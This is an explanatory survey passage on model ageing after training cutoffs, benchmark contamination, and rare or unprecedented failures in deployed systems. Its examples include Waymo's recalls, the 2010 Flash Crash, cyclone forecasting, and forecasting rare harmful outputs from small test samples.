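Sadrieh tested further ways of training models on several phrasings of the same task. Each phrasing produces its own adjustment to the model's weights. For 57% of the trainable parameters, at least two of these adjustments went in opposite directions, and averaging the adjustments cancelled about a fifth of their size. One of Sadrieh's methods, Prompt-TIES, finds the dominant direction for each parameter and averages only the adjustments that agree with it. This and a related method nearly halved the variance per example in fully fine-tuned models, with little loss of accuracy. Simply adding more phrasings to the training data raised accuracy the most but did not reliably make the answers to individual questions more consistent.

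## Language and image models as the world changes over time

A language model that answers a question consistently however it is worded can still give an answer that is years out of date. Its training data end at a date called the training cutoff, but people keep using the model long afterwards. However much web text the training data include, none of it covers events after the cutoff.

The cutoff is also less exact than the single date developers announce. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tests models on dated events, found that one model can have several partial cutoffs because different training phases add knowledge in different ways. Announced and measured cutoffs can differ by months or years.

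Time can affect a model in three ways:

- **New facts.** Jacinda Ardern became prime minister of New Zealand in late 2017. A model with a cutoff in September 2017 has no text that reports this.
- **New words and topics.** "COVID-19" did not appear in any text before late 2019, so an older model has no examples of how people use it.
- **Changed relations between inputs and correct answers.** A paper about attacks on neural networks once usually belonged under computer security in the arXiv archive. Later, such papers more often went under machine learning.

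The last of these is concept shift, which new facts can also cause. For example, "Who is the prime minister?" has a new correct answer after each change of government. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats a fact as a list of answers, each correct between a start date and an end date.

### Perplexity after the cutoff

The standard early measurement comes from Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*. They trained language models on text up to September 2017 and tested them on news and scientific abstracts from 2018 and 2019. For comparison, they trained control models on equally large collections that included other documents from the test years. The measure was

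perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)),

where N is the number of words in the test text and P is the probability that the model gave to each word after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

| Test text, 2018–2019 | Control model | Model with 2017 cutoff | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
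| News (WMT) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| News (larger collection) | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| arXiv abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The gap widened month by month on all three collections. Its size depends partly on the share of the control model's training documents that came from the test years, which was 35% for the larger news collection and 6% for WMT.

Names and numbers became outdated fastest, and politics and sport faster than lifestyle. Lazaridou and colleagues also picked out 287 words that were new or had become much more common, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning. The outdated model's perplexity on these words was 110, five times its overall perplexity. Perplexity was 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document, but only 76 the second time if the first occurrence was still within the text the model could process at once, because the model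 could then copy the word.

Lazaridou's 448-million-parameter model had 5.5% lower perplexity than the 287-million-parameter one, but its disadvantage against the control model grew just as quickly. By late 2019, the smaller control model was ahead of the larger outdated one. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) also found similar trends over time across model sizes. However, both of Lazaridou's models are very small by current standards, and a 60% increase in size is a weak test of scale.

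A newer experiment confirms the pattern, though again with small models. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, pretrained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of three web collections. They then measured

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t),

where L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s. Subtracting L(t, t) removes the effect of some years being harder to predict than others. The excess loss grew smoothly with the distance between the years, and it grew faster when a model trained on the past faced the future than the other way round.

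Task scores can rise or fall on newer data. Thomas and colleagues found that two GPT-5.6 models did worse on more recent years of a scientific citation task but better on more recent years of a news question set. The news questions end in 2020, years before GPT-5.6 appeared, so the models' training cutoff can't explain that trend. The later questions may be easier, or the training data may cover later news better. For 19 open models on 12 datasets, the latest year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average score over all earlier years did.

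### Classification and changed labels

Lower perplexity is useful only if it improves performance on a task. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on data from earlier years and tested them on later years.

| Task | Training period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from school yearbook photos | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0% | 61.3% |
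| Death in hospital (ranking score, out of 100) | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| arXiv category from a paper's title | 53.8% | 45.9% |

The drops average 11.5 points, although the paper's abstract gives an average of 20%. None of the 13 training methods was consistently better than ordinary training. For example, updating a model on one period after another raised the arXiv score to 50.3% but lowered the score for predicting hospital deaths to 63.4. As with WILDS, Yao and colleagues kept only datasets on which accuracy fell. These results, like those in *Mind the Gap*, are too old to show what models can do now. The text classifiers started from DistilBERT, a small pretrained network.

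Newer pretraining text may not be enough to keep a model accurate as the world changes. A model can read thousands of recent paper titles without learning which category their authors chose. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) used social media posts to compare models that had pretrained on text from the test period with models that had not. The newer text did not make newer labels unnecessary. Training on labelled posts from the test period helped both groups by similar amounts on two tasks involving names, and it helped the models with newer pretraining text more on topic classification.

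### Updating a model without starting again

Developers can update a model with an old cutoff by retraining it from scratch on newer data, but this is expensive. Continual pretraining instead starts from the existing weights and trains them further on the newer data. The main risk is forgetting, which developers try to limit by mixing older data with the new, a method called replay.

Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023), in *TiC-CLIP*, added dates to 12.7 billion image-text pairs from 2014 to 2022. They compared OpenAI's CLIP models, whose data end in 2020, with newer public models. OpenAI's models were about 8% worse at matching images to captions from 2021 and 2022, and the gap was larger for captions that mention COVID-19. At classifying images into ImageNet's classes, they were only about 1% worse overall, but about 4% worse on motor vehicles. The standard ImageNet shift tests did not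 reveal this ageing, and OpenAI's models even appeared slightly more robust on them. A good score on sketches of bananas, which look much as they did in 2014, is little evidence that a model can handle newer images.

Garg and colleagues then updated their own models year by year. At the largest scale, models trained only on each new year's data scored 68.9% on that year's matching task but 63.1% on earlier years. Replaying all the old data along with the new gave 68.5% on the current year and 70.7% on earlier years. It also raised ImageNet accuracy from 66.5% to 71.6%, close to the 73.3% of a model retrained from scratch.

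The saving in compute depends on how often one would otherwise retrain. Suppose training on each year's data takes one unit of compute. Retraining from scratch every year for seven years, each time on everything collected so far, takes 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 units, whereas seven updates take 7, which gives the fourfold saving in the main experiment. The two smaller collections have only four updates, so the saving is 10/4, or 2.5 times. Matching the retrained models on older tests such as ImageNet took extra compute, which reduced the fourfold saving to about 2.7 times.

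The equivalent study for language, *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), covers more time steps. It used 114 monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. The researchers updated a 3-billion-parameter model every month and compared it with a series of seven models trained from scratch about two years apart. The table gives the logarithm of perplexity relative to a model trained on all the months together. Lower is better, and 0.1 means roughly 10% higher perplexity.

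| Training | Tokens (billions) | Earlier months | Current month | Future months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates with new data only | 440 | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Updates with half old data and a falling learning rate | 440 | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retraining every two years | 1,160 | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

The model with replay performed about as well on earlier months as the retrained series, using 2.6 times less compute. It did better on the current month because a model retrained every two years is out of date for most of that time. But all three approaches did much worse on future months, so updating a model shortens the time it spends past its cutoff without making it better at handling later data.

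What the model forgets, and whether that matters, varies by subject. Replay improved results on mathematics questions and on documentation for NumPy, a programming library from 1995, because much of the useful text was old. It worsened results on documentation for PyTorch, which dates from 2016, because many of the replayed pages were older than the library. The model mostly retained facts from Wikipedia even without replay. Its perplexity on a given month's facts was often lowest years after it had trained on that month's web pages, which suggests that later pages had repeated those facts.

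### When a drop after the cutoff means memorisation

A drop in a model's scores on problems published after its training cutoff may reflect sensitivity to time, but it can also reflect memorization. Problems published before the cutoff may be in the training data along with their solutions, so a model can score well on them by recalling the answers. In that case, the drop shows that the earlier scores were too high.

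The clearest example comes from *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024), which uses dated programming contest problems to measure how often a model's first program passes every test. For the largest DeepSeek base model, the rate fell from about 60% on LeetCode problems from May 2023 to about zero on those from September, the month the DeepSeek models came out. The rate for Codestral, another coding model, fell from 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones.

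Memorised LeetCode problems explain the fall from 60% to zero much better than the passage of time does. Programming did not change that much in four months, and if models were sensitive to the passage of time, their scores on AtCoder, another contest site, should also have fallen, but those stayed fairly flat. There were only about 18 LeetCode problems a month, so small monthly changes mean little, but chance can't account for a fall this large.

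Rewording the problems is another way to tell the two explanations apart. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked. On the reworded problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop after their cutoffs. If the models had lacked some newer programming skill, they should have kept failing on the later problems even after the rewording.

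They found a similar contrast with scientific papers. On fill-in-the-blank questions copied from abstracts, three older models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower for papers published after their cutoffs, and three newer models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower. On multi-step problems that a language model wrote from theorems in papers, eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher for papers published after their cutoffs.

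That increase is a reason to doubt the method, because a model shouldn't get better at papers it can't have trained on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that newer papers may contain more trivial results, which make easier questions. Easier questions could hide a real decline. They also stress that if scores don't drop, that doesn't prove the training data and test are separate. For 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, they estimated which training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones.

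Questions about events are different because rewording them can't supply facts the model never learned. On questions about dated news events, GPT-4o-mini scored 7.6 points lower for events after its cutoff than for earlier ones with the original wording, and 5.0 points lower with new wording. The remaining drop is what one would expect from missing knowledge, although GPT-4's small drop became a gain with the new wording.

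If leaked test items caused the decline, accuracy should fall suddenly near the training cutoff. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), accuracy on medical guidelines fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines became newer, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. One likely reason is that people have had less time to repeat and discuss recent guidelines online, so these appear less often even in training data that include them.

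Recent models show little decline on tasks that depend on skill or settled knowledge. *InteractBench* (2026) found no sudden fall in performance by release year on interactive programming problems for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no visible deterioration on recent editions of two licensing exams. Most of the medicine tested in such exams was presumably established years earlier, so this finding is compatible with the result for new guidelines.

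### What web search and retrieval repair

Many current assistants can search the web before they answer. This is a form of retrieval, in which a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The model then has to find the answer in those documents instead of recalling it.

*Mind the Gap* tested how much current documents can make up for an old training cutoff. When Lazaridou and colleagues asked models to name the holders of government posts in 2019 without any documents, accuracy fell substantially as the cutoff moved further into the past. They also asked models questions about news articles from 2009 and supplied the articles. A model trained up to the end of 2008 and one trained up to the end of 2009 both scored 0.47 on F1, here a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Perplexity on new words also fell from 695 to 76 when the word had already appeared in the text,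 which suggests that even small, old models could use new information in their input.

However, the researchers had already attached the right article to each question. A search system has to decide to search, find a current source and then follow it. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, for example, all three would succeed only 73% of the time.

A model can fail at the first step, recognizing that it needs to search, because it has no obvious reason to look up an outdated fact that it assumes is still true. Searching only for events after the announced cutoff would not be enough, since measured cutoffs differ from announced ones and accuracy on medical guidelines starts falling before the cutoff. *LLMLagBench* found that smaller models were less likely to decline questions about events after their cutoffs, so it is riskier to rely on them to recognize when they need to search.

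Conflicts between sources are harder to repair because the training data, and often the search results, contain many more pages with the old answer than with the new one. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of legal questions, describes an evaluation of eight large models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, in which accuracy fell sharply on questions that needed up-to-date verdicts. The models often gave outdated answers, apparently because older literature dominated their training data. Preferring the newest page would not solve the problem, because a dispute over a contract signed in 2015 may depend on the law as it stood then. *Asking For An Old Friend* also cites research that found some models do better on older material while others favour recent information too much.

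Retrieval helps least when the relation between inputs and labels has changed. A model can find the prime minister's name in a news article, but an article won't usually show how a new treatment has changed which patients return to hospital. For that, developers need recent cases with known outcomes. Thomas and colleagues tested the value of recent labels by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to identify the causes of software vulnerabilities. With the same number of labelled examples, training only on the latest year gave accuracy 2.6 points higher on the following year than training on examples from all earlier years.

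## Rare and unprecedented events in deployed systems

People soon notice when a language model gets a country's leader wrong, because many of them ask who the prime minister is. A failure on three inputs in ten thousand can go unnoticed for much longer, even if it does more harm.

### What a test score can rule out

Suppose a model always fails on one kind of input, which makes up 0.03% of the inputs it receives. These failures lower its accuracy by at most 0.03 percentage points. A test of 10,000 images would not reveal so small a drop, because the score of a model with 99% accuracy varies by about 0.1 points by chance. Over a billion uses, however, the model would fail on such inputs 300,000 times.

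Even a perfect test score leaves room for a failure rate this high. If a model fails with probability p on each input, and the test inputs are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, a system that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. That rate would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, a developer would need about three billion tests without a failure.

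The rule also requires that the tests come from the same source as future inputs. Let q be the share of future inputs of a kind that the test omits. The error rate in use is then

error = (1 − q)·e₀ + q·e₁,

where e₀ is the error rate on the kinds of input that the test covers and e₁ is the rate on the omitted kind. More tests improve the estimate of e₀ but provide no information about e₁, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Pretraining may well lower e₁, but the test can't show whether it has.

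It also matters whether the test examples are independent. A thousand photographs of one flooded street are closer to a single test of flooding than to a thousand. Similarly, one citywide blackout is closer to a single test for a fleet of cars than to a separate test for each car.

### Driverless cars against human drivers

Self-driving cars provide the best public record of a learned system operating in an uncontrolled setting. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

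| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row implies about three serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58. Although three is a small number, the difference is too large to be luck, because a count that low would be very unlikely if the long-run average for that distance were nine or more.

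Outside researchers also found a large reduction in crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied crashes from 2021 to 2024, counting only those that a person would normally report to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

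Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different periods and different kinds of crash, and Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo's overall rate does seem to be lower, but exactly how much lower depends on such choices.

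The record provides much less evidence about the rarest outcomes. Waymo does not report a separate rate for fatal crashes because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. By the rule of three, even zero deaths in 271.3 million miles would rule out only death rates above about 1.1 per 100 million miles, and the US average for all roads is a little over one.

The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, and none of the cities in it gets much snow. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.

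### Failures without a crash

Crash rates don't include failures in which a driverless car behaves dangerously or blocks a street without hitting anything. Several such failures have led to recalls, which for these cars often means a software update.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections where the traffic lights had gone out, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat an intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, though a car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it has chosen the safest action.

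eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* quotes Waymo's explanation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the blackout caused a spike in confirmation requests and a backlog of unanswered ones. Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park.

A backlog can form quickly. Suppose 50 remote workers can each answer two requests a minute, for a total of 100. Hardly any car waits if the cars send 20 requests a minute, but if they send 150, the backlog grows by 50 every minute. After ten minutes, 500 requests are waiting, and the next car must wait five minutes for an answer, perhaps in the middle of an intersection.

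The rare event was that so many cars requested confirmation at once. Better image recognition alone would not have cleared the resulting backlog, since a car may recognise a dark traffic signal and still request confirmation. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo planned an update that would let the cars cross these intersections "more decisively". Fewer requests should prevent a backlog, but they also remove some of the human checks.

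The school-bus failures are different because they happened in a common situation. Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. The federal regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2025 after Waymo cars drove past such buses. On 10 December, Waymo notified it of a recall of 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, reports no collisions. It lists the affected software as versions from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. If that range is right, the fault came from a software update rather than a change on the roads.

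Waymo's cars went on passing stopped buses after the update of November 2025. A year later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a query into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents had occurred after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had fully deployed the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The update may still have lowered the rate of incidents. The period after it was about four times as long as the period between the August release and the update, so even a lower rate could have produced more incidents.

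A similar sequence of events occurred in freeway construction zones in 2026. In June, Waymo issued a recall after some of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). None of the eleven caused a collision or an injury.

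California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents that the state cited. In one, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. In the other, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets.

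At the end of November, Waymo issued two recalls on the same day, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and for now the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand, and as of 30 November Waymo was still working on a remedy. The 2021 problem list gave a traffic officer with a stop sign as an example of a difficult case, and five years later the most widely used driverless cars still have trouble with officers directing traffic.

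On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded, impassable stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. Waymo changed its operations that day and later recalled the software.

These failures are compatible with a 95% reduction in serious crashes, which shows that the cars handle ordinary traffic very well. Most of the failures involve a temporary change to the rules of the road, such as a closed lane or an officer's signal, which a driver has to notice and interpret. Waymo has usually responded by restricting where its cars drive until it has a fix. This protects the public by reducing the cars' exposure to the shift, but it doesn't make the system robust to it.

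### How much pretraining contributes to driving

The crash rates are for the whole system, so they don't show how much of the improvement, if any, came from pretraining. Waymo says it can expand safely partly because of remote assistance, which its cars use in "challenging or uncommon situations". It also estimates that its system has hundreds of human lifetimes of driving experience, on the road and in simulation. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

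Measuring the share due to pretraining would require comparing cars that differ only in pretraining. Removing the maps, the simulated driving or the remote workers one at a time would show what each adds. The parts probably also depend on each other. For example, a pretrained model that recognises an unfamiliar obstacle is more useful if a remote worker can then say how to get around it.

Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) contains 4,021 recorded driving segments, about 12 hours in total, chosen because each shows a kind of situation that makes up less than 0.03% of daily driving. A model receives the camera images, the car's recent motion and a route instruction, and predicts the path the car should take. Human raters have scored several possible paths from 0 to 10, and a model scores higher the closer its path is to the ones they preferred.

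*Poutine* (2025), which won the 2025 competition on this dataset, trained a general vision-language model with 3 billion parameters on about 83 hours of ordinary driving and 11 hours of Waymo's rare scenes. An early version scored 8.12 on the validation scenes, almost the same as the paths the expert drivers took, and the final version scored 7.99 on the test scenes. A general model can therefore learn to choose sensible paths in many rare scenes from very little driving data.

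This is weaker evidence about safety than it may seem. The model predicts a path through a recording, so a small error never carries the car into a situation outside that recording. The score is also an average, so a model could match the experts overall while choosing a terrible path in a few scenes. Waymo cars have already encountered every scene in the dataset, so these events are rare but not unprecedented.

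Another test, *Black Swan* (Chinchure et al., 2025), measures whether models understand surprising events. It has 1,655 videos in which something unexpected happens and more than 15,000 questions about them. In some tasks, the model sees only what comes before the event, or before and after it, and must work out what happened. In others, it receives new footage and must decide whether its earlier explanation still holds. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored up to 32% below people.

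Those models are now well out of date. Newer ones have improved on photographs of unusual situations, so they probably score higher on these videos too. Despite the benchmark's name, its videos show mishaps such as falls and collisions, which are surprising to watch but common on the web, so they test reasoning about surprise more than reasoning about unprecedented events.

### When automated systems create the shift

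In the tests above, the outside world stays fixed while the model responds to it. In a financial market, automated systems respond to each other, and together they can produce conditions that did not appear in any of their past data.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several percent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the two federal market regulators traced the start of this event, known as the Flash Crash, to a large automated sale. A fund company was using a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

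High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, which made the selling program sell faster.

A simplified model shows why the loop can run away. Let Vₜ be the trading volume in minute t and B the ordinary volume from everyone else. If each contract the program sells changes hands k times within the minute, then

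Vₜ = B + 0.09·k·Vₜ₋₁.

With k = 5, the volume settles at about 1.8 times B. With k = 12, the factor 0.09·k is 1.08, so the volume keeps growing and the program's sales grow with it. A small change in how other programs behave can thus make a harmless rule destructive.

Testing the selling program on historical prices would not have revealed this, however much data it used, because past prices do not respond to the program's orders. Simulation could help, but only if the simulated traders reacted as the real ones did that afternoon. The regulators' account is disputed in part, since prosecutors later charged a London trader with placing deceptive orders that contributed to the crash. That adds another participant to the loop but does not change how the loop works.

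### Conditions outside the record

A warming climate will produce some conditions with no counterpart in past observations, which scientists call "no-analog" conditions. An atmospheric model trained only on those observations must extrapolate to them. Researchers can't test the model on data from a future climate, but they can imitate the problem by leaving part of the historical record out of training.

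*Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) trained several versions of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather, on data from 1979 to 2015. It trained one version on the full record and another on data with no tropical cyclones of category 3 or above. It then tested how each version forecast category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

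All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather. But the one trained without strong storms could not accurately forecast category 5 storms, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weak cyclones to strong ones. This failure did not show up in its overall score, which is another example of the hidden tail problem.

The results were more encouraging when the team removed strong storms from only one ocean basin. The model kept some skill at forecasting them there, presumably because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. Training on related styles gave CLIP similar partial help with sketches. A new kind of event is easier to handle if something like it has happened somewhere else. That help may be unavailable for a climate warmer than any in the observational record. Developers can add simulations based on physical laws, but the model inherits any mistakes in them.

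### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

The rule of three uses only the fact that no test failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) gets more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing.

For each question, they estimate the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. This probability may be one in a million, far too small to show up in a few sampled replies, but they can calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of the answer. They then look at the highest probability in the test set and ask how it grows with the number of questions. They found that it follows a regular pattern:

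−ln p_max(n) ≈ C·n^(−a).

Here p_max(n) is the highest probability among n questions, and C and a are constants fitted to the test data.

Suppose the highest probability, p, that any one question produces a harmful answer is 0.01% among 1,000 questions and 0.1% among 10,000. The tenfold increase in questions multiplies −ln p by three quarters, from 9.2 to 6.9. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the highest probability among 10 million questions is about 5%. A developer who tested 10,000 questions would probably never see the harmful answer, but could still predict that some user would get it.

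Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts worked for several kinds of harmful behaviour, on up to a thousand times more questions than were used to make the forecasts. This improves on counting failures because it gives a warning before the first one. The method has two main limits. The developer must know which behaviour to look for, and the future questions must come from the same source as the test questions, so the method covers rare events but not new ones. A citywide blackout would change the source, just as one changed how many requests reached Waymo's remote workers in an hour.

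### Designing for failures that nobody predicted

Engineers often accept that a part will sometimes fail and design the system to survive the failure. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a brake cable that snaps too rarely to do so in testing, but some cable will snap once the manufacturer has sold enough cars. If each wheel has an independent brake system, the driver can still stop.

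One proposal for AI is redundancy, with one system doing a task and others checking it. If three systems each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are unrelated, all three fail together on one input in a billion. But if one input in 100,000 causes all three to fail for the same reason, joint failures are about 10,000 times as common as that calculation implies. The benefit of redundancy therefore depends almost entirely on whether the failures are related.

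Large-scale pretraining may weaken the protection that comes from using several systems to catch errors. Networks with different designs failed on many of the same ImageNet-A photographs, and models trained on separate web datasets may share gaps because those datasets tend to lack the same concepts. Clymer and colleagues recommend training the checking systems on different data and testing whether they still make the same mistakes. But systems whose mistakes are unrelated on ordinary inputs may still fail together on unusual ones.

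The San Francisco blackout shows how a backup can fail when many failures share a cause. Remote workers are a sensible backup for a single car that gets stuck, because whatever caused its problem has little effect on their ability to help. When the same event disrupts hundreds of cars, the backup fails too. The futures exchange had a safeguard better suited to a common cause. During the Flash Crash, it automatically paused trading in the falling contract for five seconds, without relying on any trading program to detect the problem, and prices then began to recover.

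Staged deployment, in which a developer expands a system's use in small steps, offers further protection by keeping each shift small and revealing a slow rise in unrelated failures before many of them coincide. Clymer and colleagues warn that related failures could cause a catastrophe with no such rise beforehand. Waymo expands in steps, from closed courses to phased tests on public roads, but it still had to withdraw from freeways after it had begun carrying passengers on them.

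A safe fallback also has to exist. Pausing a market for five seconds or parking a car at the kerb usually does little harm. But a car that stops in the middle of an intersection creates a new hazard, and some systems, such as aircraft in flight, cannot stop.

### Black swans in an unchanging world

Most work on black swans assumes that they come from a changing environment. In *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue that they can also occur in an unchanging environment, because people misjudge how likely an event is and how harmful it would be. They define this kind of black swan as an event that has a small but real probability, that people treat as impossible, and whose outcome people value too highly.

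Suppose a shortcut saves one minute per trip but carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident equivalent to losing 100,000 minutes. The expected loss from an accident is ten minutes per trip, so taking the shortcut loses nine minutes on average. Someone who treats the accident as impossible counts only the minute saved and takes the shortcut every day. When the accident happens, it surprises them even though the road hasn't changed.

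Lee and colleagues prove when misjudging rewards or probabilities matters. If a person makes a single choice and each option has a fixed reward, distorting the rewards does no harm as long as their order stays the same, because the best option still looks best. But with three possible states and two steps, distorted probabilities alone can make the wrong plan look best. They also prove that if people keep interpreting their experience through the same distortion, a gap remains between a plan's perceived value and its true value, however much experience they collect.

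Lee and colleagues' main historical example is less convincing. They attribute the 2008 collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers to a sudden correction in how investors saw it, and note that an official measure of the bank's ability to absorb losses stayed the same over its last 72 hours. But a bank depends on its lenders' confidence, so when lenders change their minds, the bank's environment has changed. The formal definition is also hard to use to decide where a particular event came from, because they show that any black swan counts as one from an unchanging world over a short enough interval, possibly a single moment.

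The hypothesis is more useful as a warning about what developers choose to test. If they consider an event impossible, they will leave it out of the test set, and its error rate e₁ will remain unknown however large the model or its training set. Stopped school buses, closed lanes and police officers were on American roads long before driverless cars. Developers can look for hazards like these in the records that police, road crews and school districts already keep, and test for them before the cars encounter them in traffic.
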